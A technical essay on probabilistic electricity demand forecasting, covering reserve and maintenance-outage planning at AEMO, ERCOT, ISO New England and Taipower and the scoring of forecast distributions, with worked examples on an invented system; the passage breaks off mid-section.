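On 22 January 2024, Queensland's peak demand beat the previous record by 8.6%. UQ Gas and Energy Transition Research Centre's *New study highlights reserve uncertainties during peak demand events in the NEM* (2025) attributes the surge to extreme heat, high humidity and a sudden drop in rooftop solar output as thick cloud crossed the south-east in the late afternoon. AEMO's forecasts were up to 750 MW too low, an error well beyond the 99th percentile of past errors for the region.

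AEMO had issued a level 2 warning but downgraded it too early, partly because of the low forecasts, so it did not start negotiating for emergency reserves. Those reserves depend on an accurate forecast at least three hours ahead. Spare generation fell to 425 MW, and might have fallen further if a demand response programme and unplanned faults on local networks had not cut demand.

A large forecast error was bound to happen eventually, but this one happened on the day of record demand, probably because the same conditions caused both. A distribution of past errors can be well calibrated over a year and still be much too narrow on the hottest afternoon of that year.

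Making the distribution depend on the weather helps only if the historical data include similar days. In Queensland, the cloud arrived while heat and humidity were still driving demand, and no earlier day had combined all three at that level of demand. ERCOT's search for similar days would have the same problem on a record day, because the 90 most similar past days would all be milder.

The current guidelines add another obstacle by limiting how fast the uncertainty measure can rise. For a Queensland half-hour up to 18 hours ahead, it can rise by at most 12 MW from one run to the next. With a run every half-hour, that is 72 MW in three hours, however much the weather forecast changes. AEMO set such limits to guard against faulty software, but they would also hold back a genuine warning.

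Weather scenarios can produce combinations that are missing from the record of past forecast errors. Akman presents a tool that turns alternative weather forecasts into demand forecasts. For 14 March in New South Wales, the main forecast had temperatures above 30 °C and a cool change at 2 p.m., while one scenario had more than 33 °C and a later change. The change came at 1:30 p.m., and demand peaked about 600 MW below the main day-ahead forecast. In mid-2024 the tool forecast only 36 hours ahead and gave no probabilities. Improvements to cover sunshine and rooftop solar were still planned, so the tool would have missed a central cause of the Queensland surge.

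### Quantile forecasts in a South African schedule

Lebotsa, Sigauke and colleagues (2018), in *Short term electricity demand forecasting using partially linear additive quantile regression*, fed quantile forecasts into a commitment model. They fitted additive quantile regressions to South African demand at 6, 7 and 8 p.m. from 2009 to 2011, and tested them on the first half of 2012. The median forecasts had average errors between 0.8% and 1%. They then scheduled 22 sources of supply for 4 January 2012, once to meet the median forecast and once to meet the 0.99 quantile.

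| Hour | Median | 0.99 quantile | Cost for the median | Cost for the 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. | 29,069 MW | 29,562 MW | R7.08 million | R7.20 million |
| 7 p.m. | 28,724 MW | 29,232 MW | R7.00 million | R7.12 million |
| 8 p.m. | 29,775 MW | 29,807 MW | R7.26 million | R7.26 million |

The two schedules differed only in the output of one coal station, and the higher one cost 1.2% more over the three hours. The extra cost is the fuel for generating more electricity, which the system would burn only if demand turned out that high. It does not include the cost of preparing for high demand, because the model set only how much each station should generate. The model assumed that every unit was already on, that starts cost nothing and that units could run at any level down to zero.

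The quantile for 8 p.m. also looks wrong. It is only 32 MW above the median, although the model's typical error at that hour in the test was about 330 MW. If errors of that size were normally distributed, the 0.99 quantile would be about 760 MW above the median. The schedule would still have had enough capacity, because Lebotsa and colleagues also required a reserve of 15%, or almost 4,500 MW. With a reserve that large, it is hard to tell a good quantile forecast from a poor one.

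### How much a distribution can save

The saving from a probabilistic forecast depends on what the operator would do without one. In the invented system, planning for the 0.99 quantile costs $42,000 in the peak hour and planning for the median costs $629,000. But no operator runs a system on the median with no reserve, so the difference is a poor estimate of real savings.

A fairer comparison is with a fixed reserve that is right on average. Suppose the forecast error has a standard deviation of 500 MW on half of all days (calm days) and 1,000 MW on the other half (uncertain days). The best fixed reserve is about 2,060 MW, which is more than necessary on calm days and leaves a 2% risk of shortage on uncertain days. A reserve based on each day's distribution is 1,165 MW on calm days and 2,330 MW on uncertain days. This reduces the average reserve by 15% and the average cost of shortages and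 excess by 17%, from about $48,500 to $40,000 per peak hour. If electricity costs $30 per MWh, the saving is about 0.7% of that hour's bill.

Using the demand distribution improves on a fixed reserve only by distinguishing days with low forecast uncertainty from days with high uncertainty. If the standard deviation were 780 MW every day, a fixed reserve would do just as well.

Neither Khan's account of the ERCOT model nor the South African study measures such a saving on real days, and Yu and Tang's 38% cut in capacity is measured against an inflated baseline. Browell and Fasiolo's lower reserve for a given risk in Great Britain is better evidence, but the saving is in MW, not money. A convincing test would schedule a year or more of past days with both methods, include start-up costs and actual breakdowns, and compare the money spent at the same level of reliability. It would also have to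 compare the new method with the operator's real reserve rules.

### Computing cost, transparency and market rules

Scenario optimisation takes a lot of computation. A system with 100 units has 2,400 on/off decisions for one day. It also has 2,400 output levels to choose with a single forecast, or 240,000 with 100 scenarios. Operators can reduce the number of scenarios by merging similar ones, but merging tends to remove the rare ones that cause shortages. ERCOT's approach takes much less computation because it calculates a margin for each simulated week instead of finding the best schedule for it. For most systems, a reserve quantile that varies with the weather is the sensible first step. Scenarios are more likely to be worth the extra computation where batteries and slow units make decisions in one hour affect many others.

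A second objection is that outsiders can't easily check the result. Any plant owner can verify that reserve covers the largest unit, but few could reproduce a quantile from a model that AEMO retrains every three months. Publishing the inputs and how often demand exceeded the quantile would make checking easier. Akman argues that splitting AEMO's single measure by source of uncertainty would also make it more intuitive.

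Market rules are a harder obstacle because many of them require a single number. A schedule that is cheapest on average over many scenarios may include a unit that loses money on the day, and the rules have to specify who pays for it. AEMO already assesses reserve on median demand and uses the 95% confidence level only to decide how much reserve is enough. The groups that asked for a 50% level therefore had a weak argument when they said it would match other market processes, which use 50% POE demand. Rules can also be written around probabilities. Australia's rules require AEMO to specify at least three probability levels for declaring a lack of reserve, although plant owners still see the result as a trigger in MW for each half-hour.

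## Scheduling maintenance weeks ahead

Maintenance removes capacity for days or weeks, and owners usually schedule it while the forecast distribution of demand is still wide. ISO New England's *Scheduling reliability, one generator at a time* describes a team that handles about 6,500 outage requests a year from some 400 generators. The requests are for outages from one day to two years ahead, and the work takes one to five weeks.

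Refusing or moving an outage also has drawbacks. In ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2022), a market participant argued that an owner who moves an outage to help the grid must be allowed to take it later. Otherwise, owners have a strong reason not to move it. According to other comments published by ERCOT (2022), limits on planned outages could reduce reliability because plants need the maintenance to stay available. If the grid operator refuses an outage in May to avoid a shortage, the plant may break down in August.

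### The margin on a single day

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

margin = total capacity − planned outages − forced outages − peak demand − reserve.

Total capacity includes imports and the expected output of wind and solar farms at the time of the peak. If the margin is negative, the operator has to use some of its reserve. Customers lose power only if the shortfall is larger than the reserve, so the loss-of-load probability comes from the same sum without the reserve term.

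Suppose the invented system has 52,000 MW of capacity and a reserve of 1,500 MW. Thirty days ahead, peak demand has a median of 40,000 MW and a standard deviation of 2,090 MW. Let forced outages average 2,500 MW, with a standard deviation of 800 MW, and be independent of demand. With no planned outages, the margin has a median of 8,000 MW and a standard deviation of √(2,090² + 800²), or about 2,240 MW. If both distributions are normal, the risks are:

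| Planned outages | Chance of using some reserve | Loss-of-load probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 MW | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 2,800 MW | 1% | 0.14% |
| 4,300 MW | 5% | 1% |
| 5,100 MW | 10% | 2.5% |

An operator who accepts a 1% chance of using reserve can therefore release 2,800 MW. Seven days ahead, the standard deviation of demand is only 1,390 MW, so if the median is still 40,000 MW, the operator can release 4,300 MW at the same risk. The extra 1,500 MW is useful only for short jobs that an owner can arrange within a week. It disappears if the forecast changes to hotter weather and the median rises by 1,500 MW.

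Planners can also use the probability of a shortage to divide outages among weeks. One more MW of planned outage adds 1 MW to the shortage on days when the margin is already negative and nothing on other days, so it raises the expected shortage by 1 MW times the probability of a shortage. Moving 1 MW of outage from a week with a daily risk of 3% to a week with a daily risk of 1% lowers the expected shortage by 0.02 MW per day. The total expected shortage is lowest when the risks are equal, unless the work can't be moved or fuel costs differ. Adams, Allen and Morzuch (1991), in *Probability distributions of short-term electricity peak load forecasts*, describe utilities as scheduling maintenance to equalise the risks of a shortfall.

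### From one day to a three-week outage

Suppose an outage lasts 21 days and the chance of a shortage is 1% on each of them. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one shortage is

1 − 0.99²¹ = 19%.

If either all of the days are short or none is, the chance is 1%. The 21 daily distributions are identical in both cases, so improving the daily quantiles cannot show which figure is closer.

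The expected number of shortage days is 21 × 0.01 = 0.21 in both cases, because expected values add whether or not the days are independent. Dependence changes only how the shortages cluster. An outage with at least one shortage day has 1.1 of them on average if the days are independent and 21 if they are completely dependent.

Real margins are somewhere in between. If they are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 between consecutive days that is multiplied by 0.8 for each further day, the chance of at least one shortage during the outage is about 12%. Outages with any shortage then have about 1.8 shortage days on average.

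The difference affects how much capacity the operator can release. Suppose the operator wants the chance of any shortage over the 21 days to be at most 1%. If the days move together, 2,800 MW can be out, as before. If they are independent, the daily risk has to be below 0.05%, so only about 600 MW can be out.

The right measure depends on the consequences of a shortage. If the cost of shortages rises in proportion to the MW short, the operator can add up the expected shortage for each day without information about dependence between days. An operator that wants to avoid any emergency during the outage needs the probability of at least one.

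Reliability standards often limit the expected number of loss-of-load events. The Texas Administrative Code allows an average of 0.1 a year. One event every ten years would meet that limit, but so would ten events in one year out of a hundred. The code also separately limits how long an event lasts and how much load the operator sheds. An event must be shorter than 12 hours, with a 1% tolerance.

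### Simulating the whole outage

To estimate the chance of at least one shortage, the forecaster simulates the whole outage period many times:

1. Run a continuous 21-day weather path, from a past year or a subseasonal ensemble, through the demand model to get each day's peak.
2. Add demand errors as a sequence. Part of the error should stay the same for the whole period, because a data centre missing from the model raises every day's peak.
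3. Simulate breakdowns and repairs from day to day. A unit that fails on Monday may still be out on Thursday.
4. Subtract the planned outages and the reserve to get each day's margin.

Suppose 120 of 1,000 paths contain a shortage, and there are 210 shortage days across all paths. The chance of at least one shortage is 12%, and the expected number of shortage days is 0.21. The forecaster can also run the same paths with and without the planned outage to see how much of the risk the outage causes.

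The main weakness is the small number of weather paths. Fifteen past years give 15 paths for the same three weeks, and shifting the dates by a few days adds paths that overlap heavily. If the true chance is 12%, an estimate from 15 independent years has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Simulating more breakdowns for each year doesn't reduce this error, because it adds no new heat waves.

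A scheduling program can also apply the probability limit to whole paths. *Chance-Constrained Outage Scheduling using a Machine Learning Proxy* (Dalal, Gilboa and colleagues, 2018) looks for the cheapest schedule that meets two conditions, each with 95% probability. The average load shed over the planning period must not exceed 0.5% of load capacity, and the grid must survive, on average, at least 80% of possible single failures.

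Simulating every hour of several months for every candidate schedule would take too long. Dalal and colleagues therefore sampled conditions for a month, then for days within it, and simulated consecutive hours only in short windows. They also replaced each unit commitment calculation with the stored solution to a similar problem. On two standard test networks, their schedules were cheaper and more reliable than the other candidates.

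This study covers transmission line outages, but the method would also work for power plant outages. The method's short windows preserve hot spells of a few days. Only a weather factor that changes monthly captures dependence over several weeks, so simulating a three-week plant outage would require longer windows.

### Forecasting the weekly peak directly

Early researchers avoided part of the dependence problem by forecasting the highest peak of each week. If capacity is constant through the week, the chance that the weekly peak exceeds it is the chance of at least one shortage that week, so there is no need to model how the seven daily peaks vary together.

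The thesis *Forecasting of the distribution of weekly peak electricity demand* used such distributions to choose outage dates. Its model calculated a utility's expected annual cost of generation and unmet demand under any outage schedule. As an illustration, it selected 1981 schedules for two Wisconsin utilities. Including generation costs matters because replacing a cheap unit's output may be expensive even in the week with the lowest risk of shortage.

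Adams and colleagues compared three regression models. The first predicted weekly peaks from a time trend and indicator variables, the second predicted them from weather and socioeconomic variables, and the third was a daily version of the second. They used each model to simulate a distribution of weekly peaks, then compared it with actual peaks in the data used for fitting and in later data. The two weekly models were statistically equivalent, and the daily model was significantly worse.

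The daily model may have done worse because deriving a weekly peak from it requires simulating days with the right correlation between them. The weather variables may have added little because the simulations drew them from their usual distribution for the week, not from a forecast. Better subseasonal forecasts could make these variables more useful for weeks 3 and 4.

Weekly peaks only partly solve the problem for a longer outage. If each of three weeks has a 5% chance of a shortage, the chance over the whole outage is 5% if the shortages all occur in the same scenarios and 14% if the weeks are independent. That range is much narrower than the 1% to 19% from daily peaks, but a weekly peak doesn't give the number of shortage days and is awkward to use when a unit returns midweek.

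### ERCOT's limit on planned outages

Under its *Methodology for Calculating the Resource Planned Outage Limit* (2026), ERCOT uses probability distributions to set a binding limit on how much capacity may be out for planned work on each day of the next 60 months. Huang (2025), in *ERCOT Maximum Daily Resource Planned Outage Capacity Methodology Revision*, explains that owners of thermal plants can book outages up to the limit on a first-come basis. ERCOT automatically rejects a request that would exceed the limit during the outage.

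The current version, 3.0, took effect on 10 August 2026. It mainly renamed the limit and put a separate one for batteries into use. The move to distributions came with version 2.0 in July 2025. The main inputs for thermal plants depend on the lead time:

| Input | More than 7 days ahead | 7 days or less |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Distribution from the latest long-term forecast and 15 years of weather | One selected forecast |
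| Wind and solar | Distributions from the past three years | One selected forecast for each |
| Breakdowns | Distribution from the past three years | Unplanned outages already reported |
| Batteries | A percentage of capacity set for each year | 50% of available capacity |

The method discards useful information on both sides of its seven-day division. For day 8, it uses the long-term forecast and past weather, although a weather ensemble could narrow or shift the demand distribution. For day 7, it uses a single demand figure, which omits the uncertainty the same ensemble could show. If that figure is the median, and breakdowns on average match what owners have already reported, scheduling maintenance up to the limit leaves about an even chance of needing some of the reserve. ERCOT's separate seven-day simulation of net load and outages could supply the missing distribution.

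ERCOT calculates the limit day by day, so a three-week outage qualifies if it fits under each of the 21 daily limits. The methodology sets no limit on the chance of a shortage over the whole outage. It also doesn't give a target probability for each day or explain how the distributions for demand, wind, solar and breakdowns are combined. Treating demand and wind separately would understate the risk of a hot day with little wind. Nuclear plants are exempt from the limit, so total planned outages can exceed it.

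### Floors that override the risk

The limit for thermal plants must average at least 2,500 MW over the summer (June to August) and 5,000 MW over the winter (December to February), though it can be lower on single days. These minimums ensure that owners can do some work in every season, but ERCOT can't always keep risk at the level it has chosen as a result.

Suppose the invented system had 50,000 MW of capacity instead of 52,000 MW. Planners could then schedule only 800 MW of outages while keeping the chance of using reserve at 1%. Scheduling 2,500 MW would raise that chance to about 6%.

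ERCOT also applies the first year's limit to all later years and calculates the resulting risk. In the invented system, demand growth of 3% a year with no new plants would raise the risk of a 2,800 MW outage from 1% to about 4% after one year and 11% after two. Huang reports that the risk of falling below target reserves in Texas also rises significantly in later years. For some of those years, ERCOT projected a risk above the fixed level even with no planned outages, so no limit could have met that level.

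The earlier *ERCOT Risk Based Maximum Daily Resource Planned Outage Capacity (MDRPOC) Methodology Update* (Huang, 2025) tied the limit more closely to past outages. It proposed setting the limit at the capacity allowed under a selected risk level or the capacity out in 2024, whichever was larger. Both designs treat maintenance as a need ERCOT has to accommodate, and the distributions mostly measure how much risk it takes by doing so.

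According to ERCOT's *Minutes of the Technical Advisory Committee (TAC) Meeting* (2025), the committee of market participants endorsed the new method on 28 May 2025. Ten members abstained, including the generating companies Calpine, Vistra and Jupiter Power, and some participants asked for more time to review it.

Approval of an outage isn't final either. ERCOT can issue an advance notice that it may have to adjust outages, which gives owners a chance to move them first. ERCOT (2025) lists notices for at least five dates in April and May 2024, for amounts between 2,832 and 9,950 MW. ERCOT had issued none in spring 2025 by 8 April.

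### The 2022 method and its critics

The first version, in ERCOT's *Methodology for Calculating Maximum Daily Resource Planned Outage Capacity* (2022), used one number for each input. Demand beyond seven days was the median of past load profiles, smoothed with a rolling seven-day average. Wind and solar were at the 10th percentile of their output in past peak hours, and breakdowns were at the 99th percentile. Rickerson (2022), in *Approval of Methodology for Calculating Maximum Daily Resource Planned Outage Capacity*, gives the figures, in MW:

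| Term | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal and hydro plants | 66,134 | 64,153 |
| Plants that can switch between grids | 3,133 | 3,056 |
| Mothballed plants that could return | 378 | 588 |
| Plants on private networks | 2,875 | 3,210 |
| Links to other grids | 720 | 850 |
| Wind and solar | 9,402 | 4,883 |
| Customers who respond to prices | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Breakdowns | −13,567 | −8,316 |
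| Reserve | −6,500 | −6,500 |
| Left for demand and planned outages | 64,075 | 63,424 |

New plants would add to the last row. If median demand in a spring week were 50,000 MW, the limit would be about 14,000 MW. The two seasons are within 700 MW of each other, so almost all the seasonal difference in the limit comes from the demand forecast.

As chair of the same committee, Lange (2022) presented market participants' objections to ERCOT's board in *Approval of Methodology for Calculating Maximum Daily Resource Planned Outage Capacity*. The committee had endorsed neither ERCOT's method nor an alternative. Its members thought that the wind and solar figures were too low, and that the 99th percentile for breakdowns applied a worst case to an entire season. At a minimum, they wanted symmetrical percentiles, with breakdowns at the 90th if wind and solar were at the 10th. They also called the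 6,500 MW reserve arbitrary.

The critics were right that combining several cautious figures overstates the need for capacity, since the worst wind and the worst breakdowns rarely coincide. The figures were particularly restrictive in spring, one of the main seasons for maintenance, when the allowance for breakdowns was over 5,000 MW larger than in summer. But symmetrical percentiles wouldn't have given a known level of risk either, because the method left out the uncertainty in demand.

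The invented system, which has no wind or solar farms, shows the effect of that omission. Using median demand and the 99th percentile of breakdowns, the 2022 approach would allow about 6,100 MW of planned outages 30 days ahead, and the chance of using reserve would be 20% despite the cautious figure for breakdowns. With the 90th percentile of breakdowns, the limit would be 7,000 MW and the chance 32%. In Texas, the low figures for wind and solar and the large reserve would have offset some of this risk, but nobody could tell from the formula how much.

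The smoothing could also lower the demand figure. In the invented system, demand usually falls from 40,000 MW midweek to 35,000 MW on Sunday, and the seven-day average is about 38,600 MW. A limit on maintenance outages based on that average would be 1,400 MW too high for a Tuesday and 3,600 MW too low for a Sunday.

Another dispute was about when owners could do the work. ERCOT staff first proposed a limit of zero planned outages from mid-June to mid-September, according to R Street Institute's *ERCOT observers warn of increased generation forced outages with rule change*. Rickerson calculated that the later proposal allowed 38% more planned outages in 2022 than owners had taken in 2021, and at least 22% more in every year to 2026. Lange reported the objection that much of this allowance was in January to March, early May and late November, when bad weather is more likely to force cancellations.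 Participants asked for the limit to be at least 10,000 MW in spring and autumn.

In the 2022 version, the summer and winter limits could not exceed 105% of the highest planned outages in the same season of the previous three years. The present version sets floors for those seasons instead. ERCOT made the change because demand growth would have pushed the old limit well below the amount of maintenance owners had historically done.

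Using distributions addresses the complaint about combined worst cases, but the breakdown distribution is based on the past three years. If tighter limits on maintenance lead to more breakdowns, the distribution will reflect the increase only gradually, and the risk calculation will at first underestimate the risk of refusing maintenance.

### Australia's medium-term assessment

In Australia, the market operator, AEMO, informs owners about risk instead of setting a daily limit. The Australian Energy Regulator's *PASA Compliance Bulletin* (2025) says the medium-term assessment covers up to 36 months at daily resolution. AEMO calculates the risk of shortages for the first 24 months, in two separate sets of simulations.

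The "reliability run" estimates how much energy customers will go without in a year. It combines at least eight historical weather years with annual peak demands at the 10% and 50% POE levels, and simulates at least 100 random patterns of breakdowns for each case. The expected unserved energy is

0.304 × average at 10% POE + 0.392 × average at 50% POE + 0.304 × average at 90% POE.

AEMO normally takes the 90% POE term to be zero without simulating it. If the average is 2,000 MWh at 10% POE and 300 MWh at 50% POE, the expected figure is about 730 MWh. The weights give the three demand levels the same variance as a normal distribution, since the 10% and 90% levels are 1.28 standard deviations from the middle and 2 × 0.304 × 1.28² is about 1. The highest of the three levels is the 10% POE, so the estimate will be zero if shortages begin only at a 5% POE demand.

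Each weather year is a continuous sequence, so this run keeps hot days together. But heat waves appear only on the dates they occurred in those years, which is a weakness when scheduling maintenance. A week in late November can look safe just because none of the eight years had a heat wave that week.

AEMO therefore makes a second run for scheduling outages, the "loss of load probability run", which assumes bad weather every day. For each weekday in each month, it picks the historical day with the highest demand after subtracting wind and solar output. In AEMO's example for February, the Monday comes from 2012–13, the Tuesday from 2009–10 and the Wednesday from 2016–17. AEMO repeats the resulting week through the month and simulates up to 500 patterns of breakdowns. If 50 of 500 patterns have a shortage in a given half-hour, the probability for that half-hour is 10%. AEMO uses the highest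 half-hourly probability as the figure for the day.

This figure is the chance of a shortage given very bad weather, not the overall chance of one that day, though it is useful for comparing dates. If weather that bad came on one day in 50, and shortages occurred at no other time, a published 10% would mean a real risk of 0.2%. An owner also can't combine 21 daily figures into a risk for a three-week outage, because AEMO treats each day independently and gives all of them extreme weather. The highest half-hourly probability can also be lower than the chance of a shortage at some point that day, for the same reason that the highest hourly median is usually below the median daily peak.

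The daily 10% and 50% POE peaks that AEMO publishes are separate from both runs. AEMO calculates them by multiplying the season's forecast peak by one factor for the week and another for the weekday, then subtracting the output of smaller and other unscheduled generators. If the season's 10% POE peak is 45,000 MW and the factors are 0.90 and 0.95, the result before the subtraction is about 38,500 MW. The chance that demand exceeds this level on that day may not be 10%, because the method scales a seasonal extreme and doesn't estimate the distribution of demand for that day.

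In May 2026, AEMO's *MT PASA Process Description Minor Amendments* (2026) kept the 10% and 50% POE levels as the minimum basis for the assessment. It also proposed specifying that available capacity includes plants that owners can recall within 72 hours, whereas an earlier version used 24 hours. The longer period would count more capacity as available, but the added capacity helps only if the forecast gives three days' warning of the shortage.

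### Taiwan's ten-day peaks and New England's two forecasts

Taipower, Taiwan's main utility, forecasts the highest instantaneous peak in each ten-day period in its *Power Supply and Demand Forecast for the Next Sixty Days*. It compares each peak with available capacity, including emergency units, and shows the reserve as a percentage with a coloured light. It updates the outlook on the 1st, 11th and 21st of each month, using the state of its generating units and a long-term weather forecast.

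A forecast of the highest peak over ten days is more useful for scheduling maintenance than ten daily medians, because the system has to manage without the plant even on the worst day of the outage. In the invented system 30 days ahead, the expected highest peak of ten similar days would be about 3,200 MW above the daily median if the days were independent, and less if hot days came in runs. But Taipower publishes only one value for each period, so plant owners can see that the reserve is expected to be, say, 8%, but not how likely it is to fall to 3%.

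Under ISO New England's *Resource Maintenance and Outage Scheduling* (2023), resource owners must request maintenance dates, which the operator approves or denies. The operator's *Annual Maintenance Schedule* lists planned outages and includes an "operable capacity" analysis, which calculates the margin between available resources and expected demand plus required reserves. In November 2026, the operator posted a new file almost every day. It also publishes a 21-day outlook for energy supplies, which gives owners time to replenish fuel or reschedule maintenance, according to *A primer on ISO-NE’s 21-day forecast for New England’s energy supplies*.

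ISO New England's *2026 pre summer briefing* (2026) forecasts that the summer's highest peak will be 25,228 MW in typical weather and 26,473 MW in above-average weather. Planners usually call these the 50/50 and 90/10 forecasts, which are the 50% and 10% POE levels of that peak.

Suppose 26,000 MW is left after outages and reserve. The margin is then 772 MW in typical weather and −473 MW in above-average weather, so the chance of a shortfall at some time in the summer is between 10% and 50%. Fitting a normal distribution to the two points gives about 21%. For a unit that is out only for the first three weeks of June, the chance is lower, because the summer's highest peak may well come after the unit has returned. To calculate how much lower, the operator needs a distribution for those three weeks, not just the two seasonal figures.

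## Measuring the quality of a probabilistic forecast

Operators release plants and set reserves based on stated risks, such as 1% or 5%, which can be only as accurate as the demand distribution used to calculate them. Forecasters judge a distribution by averaging a score over many days. The choice of score can change which forecast ranks best.

### Proper scores

A score is proper if forecasters get the best average result by stating the distribution they actually believe. With lower scores being better, this means that if the peak y follows the distribution G, then

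average of S(G, y) ≤ average of S(F, y)

for every other distribution F. If the two sides are equal only when F is G, the score is strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking scores favor forecasters who misstate the probability. Suppose the peak has a 30% chance of exceeding 42,000 MW, and the score is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the peak exceeds that level, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecaster who states 30% averages 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while one who states 0% averages 0.30.

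Squaring the difference solves the problem. If the true probability is q and the stated one is p, the average squared difference is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. The second term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. This is the Brier score, published in 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit.

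### Four scores for one forecast

In this example, the invented system's day-ahead forecast is a normal distribution with a median of 40,000 MW and a standard deviation of 780 MW. Its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are 39,000 and 41,000 MW. The actual peak is 41,500 MW.

The average pinball loss is the mean of the pinball losses at several quantile levels. Here the losses are 250 MW at level 0.1, 750 MW at 0.5 and 450 MW at 0.9, so the average is 483 MW.

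The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the peak is at most x and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the event "the peak is at most x", added up over every x. The CRPS is also twice the integral of the pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1. In the example it is 1,076 MW, so the average pinball loss over all levels is 538 MW. The three levels above gave a rough approximation of that figure.

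If the forecast is a set of simulated peaks, the CRPS is their average distance from the actual peak minus half their average distance from one another, counting each peak's zero distance from itself. If simulated peaks of 39,000, 40,000 and 41,000 MW are on average 1,500 MW from the actual peak, the CRPS is 1,500 − 444 = 1,056 MW. *ScoringBench* (2026) notes that the CRPS of a single-value forecast is its absolute error, since there is no spread to subtract. An operator can therefore compare a new distribution with an old single-value forecast on the same scale.

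The interval score, or Winkler score, judges a range from l to u that should contain the peak with probability 1 − α:

(u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which the peak falls outside the range.

For the 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the score is 2,000 + 10 × 500 = 7,000 MW. Multiplying this score by α/2 gives 700 MW, which is the sum of the pinball losses at levels 0.1 and 0.9. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) defines its interval score as this sum. In the feeder test by Kaas and colleagues, every model's Winkler score is 40 times its pinball loss, so the agreement between the two rankings is not extra evidence.

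The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast density and y is the actual peak. It depends only on how much probability the forecaster placed close to y. In the example it is 9.43, using natural logarithms and a density per MW.

Now suppose that peaks really do follow this distribution, and that two rival forecasts have the right median but half or twice the right standard deviation. The long-run average scores are:

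| Forecast | Pinball loss, three levels | CRPS | 80% interval score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow (390 MW) | 219 | 476 | 3,461 | 8.89 |
| Correct (780 MW) | 195 | 440 | 2,738 | 8.08 |
| Too wide (1,560 MW) | 238 | 511 | 4,024 | 8.40 |

The correct forecast ranks first in every column, as it must with proper scores. The logarithmic score ranks the wide forecast second, but the other three rank the narrow one second. All real forecasts are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the score has to suit the purpose.

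The CRPS must be averaged over many days because a worse forecast can score better on a single day. On the day with a peak of 41,500 MW, the wide forecast had a CRPS of 899 MW, lower than that of the correct forecast.

### Where each score misleads

The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecast that assigns very low density to the observed peak. If a forecaster uses an extreme value distribution with an upper limit of 42,790 MW and the peak reaches 43,000 MW, the score is infinite, and the average score stays infinite however good the forecasts are on other days. An operator may want this severity when judging a reliability forecast, but it also means that one faulty meter reading can decide a comparison. The score requires a density, so a forecaster who has only quantiles or simulated peaks must first smooth them, and the result depends partly on the smoothing.

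The CRPS penalizes bad forecasts less severely and is in MW, but it hardly responds to the tail. The normal and Student's t distributions compared earlier have 0.999 quantiles almost 1,500 MW apart, yet if the normal is correct, using the Student's t instead raises the average CRPS by only about 0.4%. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that for any distribution, there is another with a different kind of tail whose average score is arbitrarily close.

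Research shows that the CRPS gives more weight to days with a wide distribution. A perfect forecast has an average CRPS of 282 MW on days when the standard deviation is 500 MW and 564 MW when it is 1,000 MW. A 10% improvement on the more uncertain days therefore counts twice as much as the same improvement on the less uncertain ones. Rescaled versions of the CRPS correct for this.

Pinball loss averaged over quantile levels has the same weakness in the tail, because the losses at high levels are small. For the correct forecast, the average loss is 311 MW at the median, 137 MW at level 0.9 and 21 MW at level 0.99. If the 0.99 quantile were 500 MW too low, demand would exceed it on 4.6% of days instead of 1%, but the loss at that level would rise by only 7 MW, and the average over 99 levels by 0.07 MW. Anyone who relies on the 0.99 quantile should check its loss separately.

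The interval score evaluates only the two ends of the range, so a forecast with a poor median or a badly wrong 0.99 quantile can still have an excellent 80% interval.

### Calibration checks

A proper score combines calibration and information in one number. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how to split the average into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of climatology. Discrimination is how much the forecast would improve on climatology if its probabilities were corrected, and miscalibration is how much leaving them uncorrected adds to the score. Suppose the median of the day-ahead forecast changes from day to day, and the season's peaks have a standard deviation of 2,090 MW. Climatology then has a CRPS of 1,179 MW. The forecast that is too wide has a miscalibration of 71 MW and a discrimination of 739 MW, so it scores 71 − 739 + 1,179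 = 511 MW. It discriminates as well as the correct forecast, so recalibrating it would remove the whole 71 MW.

The simplest check of calibration is coverage, the share of peaks that fall inside an interval or stay at or below a quantile. Coverage tests one interval or level at a time, so forecasters use the probability integral transform (PIT) to test all levels together. The PIT value is F(y), the level at which the actual peak y fell in that day's forecast distribution F. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

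A histogram of PIT values shows how a forecast is miscalibrated. With 200 days and ten bars, each bar should contain about 20 days. Peaks fall in the tails of the narrow forecast too often, so its two outermost bars would contain about 52 days each, giving a U shape. The wide forecast would have about one day in each outermost bar and a hump in the middle. If forecasts are generally too low, the bars rise to the right. Chance alone gives each bar a standard deviation of about 4 days, so bars of 14 and 27 are no cause for concern.

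A flat histogram doesn't prove that a forecast is good, because it can also come from climatology, or from a forecast that is too narrow on hot days and too wide on mild ones, if the two faults roughly cancel. Separate histograms for days with high and low forecast temperatures would reveal these faults.

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities, usually for one event. Suppose the forecaster gave about a 20% chance of a peak above 42,000 MW on each of 40 days, and the peak exceeded that level on 14 of them. The stated probability is 20% and the observed frequency is 35%, so the point is well off the diagonal, where the two are equal. The expected number was 8, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so the gap is probably not due to chance alone. Points based on only five or six days can be far from the diagonal by chance.

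### One year can't test a 0.99 quantile

Demand should exceed a correct 0.99 quantile on an average of 3.65 days in a 365-day year. If days are independent, the standard deviation of that count is √(365 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 1.9 days, so a count from zero to seven would not be unusual.

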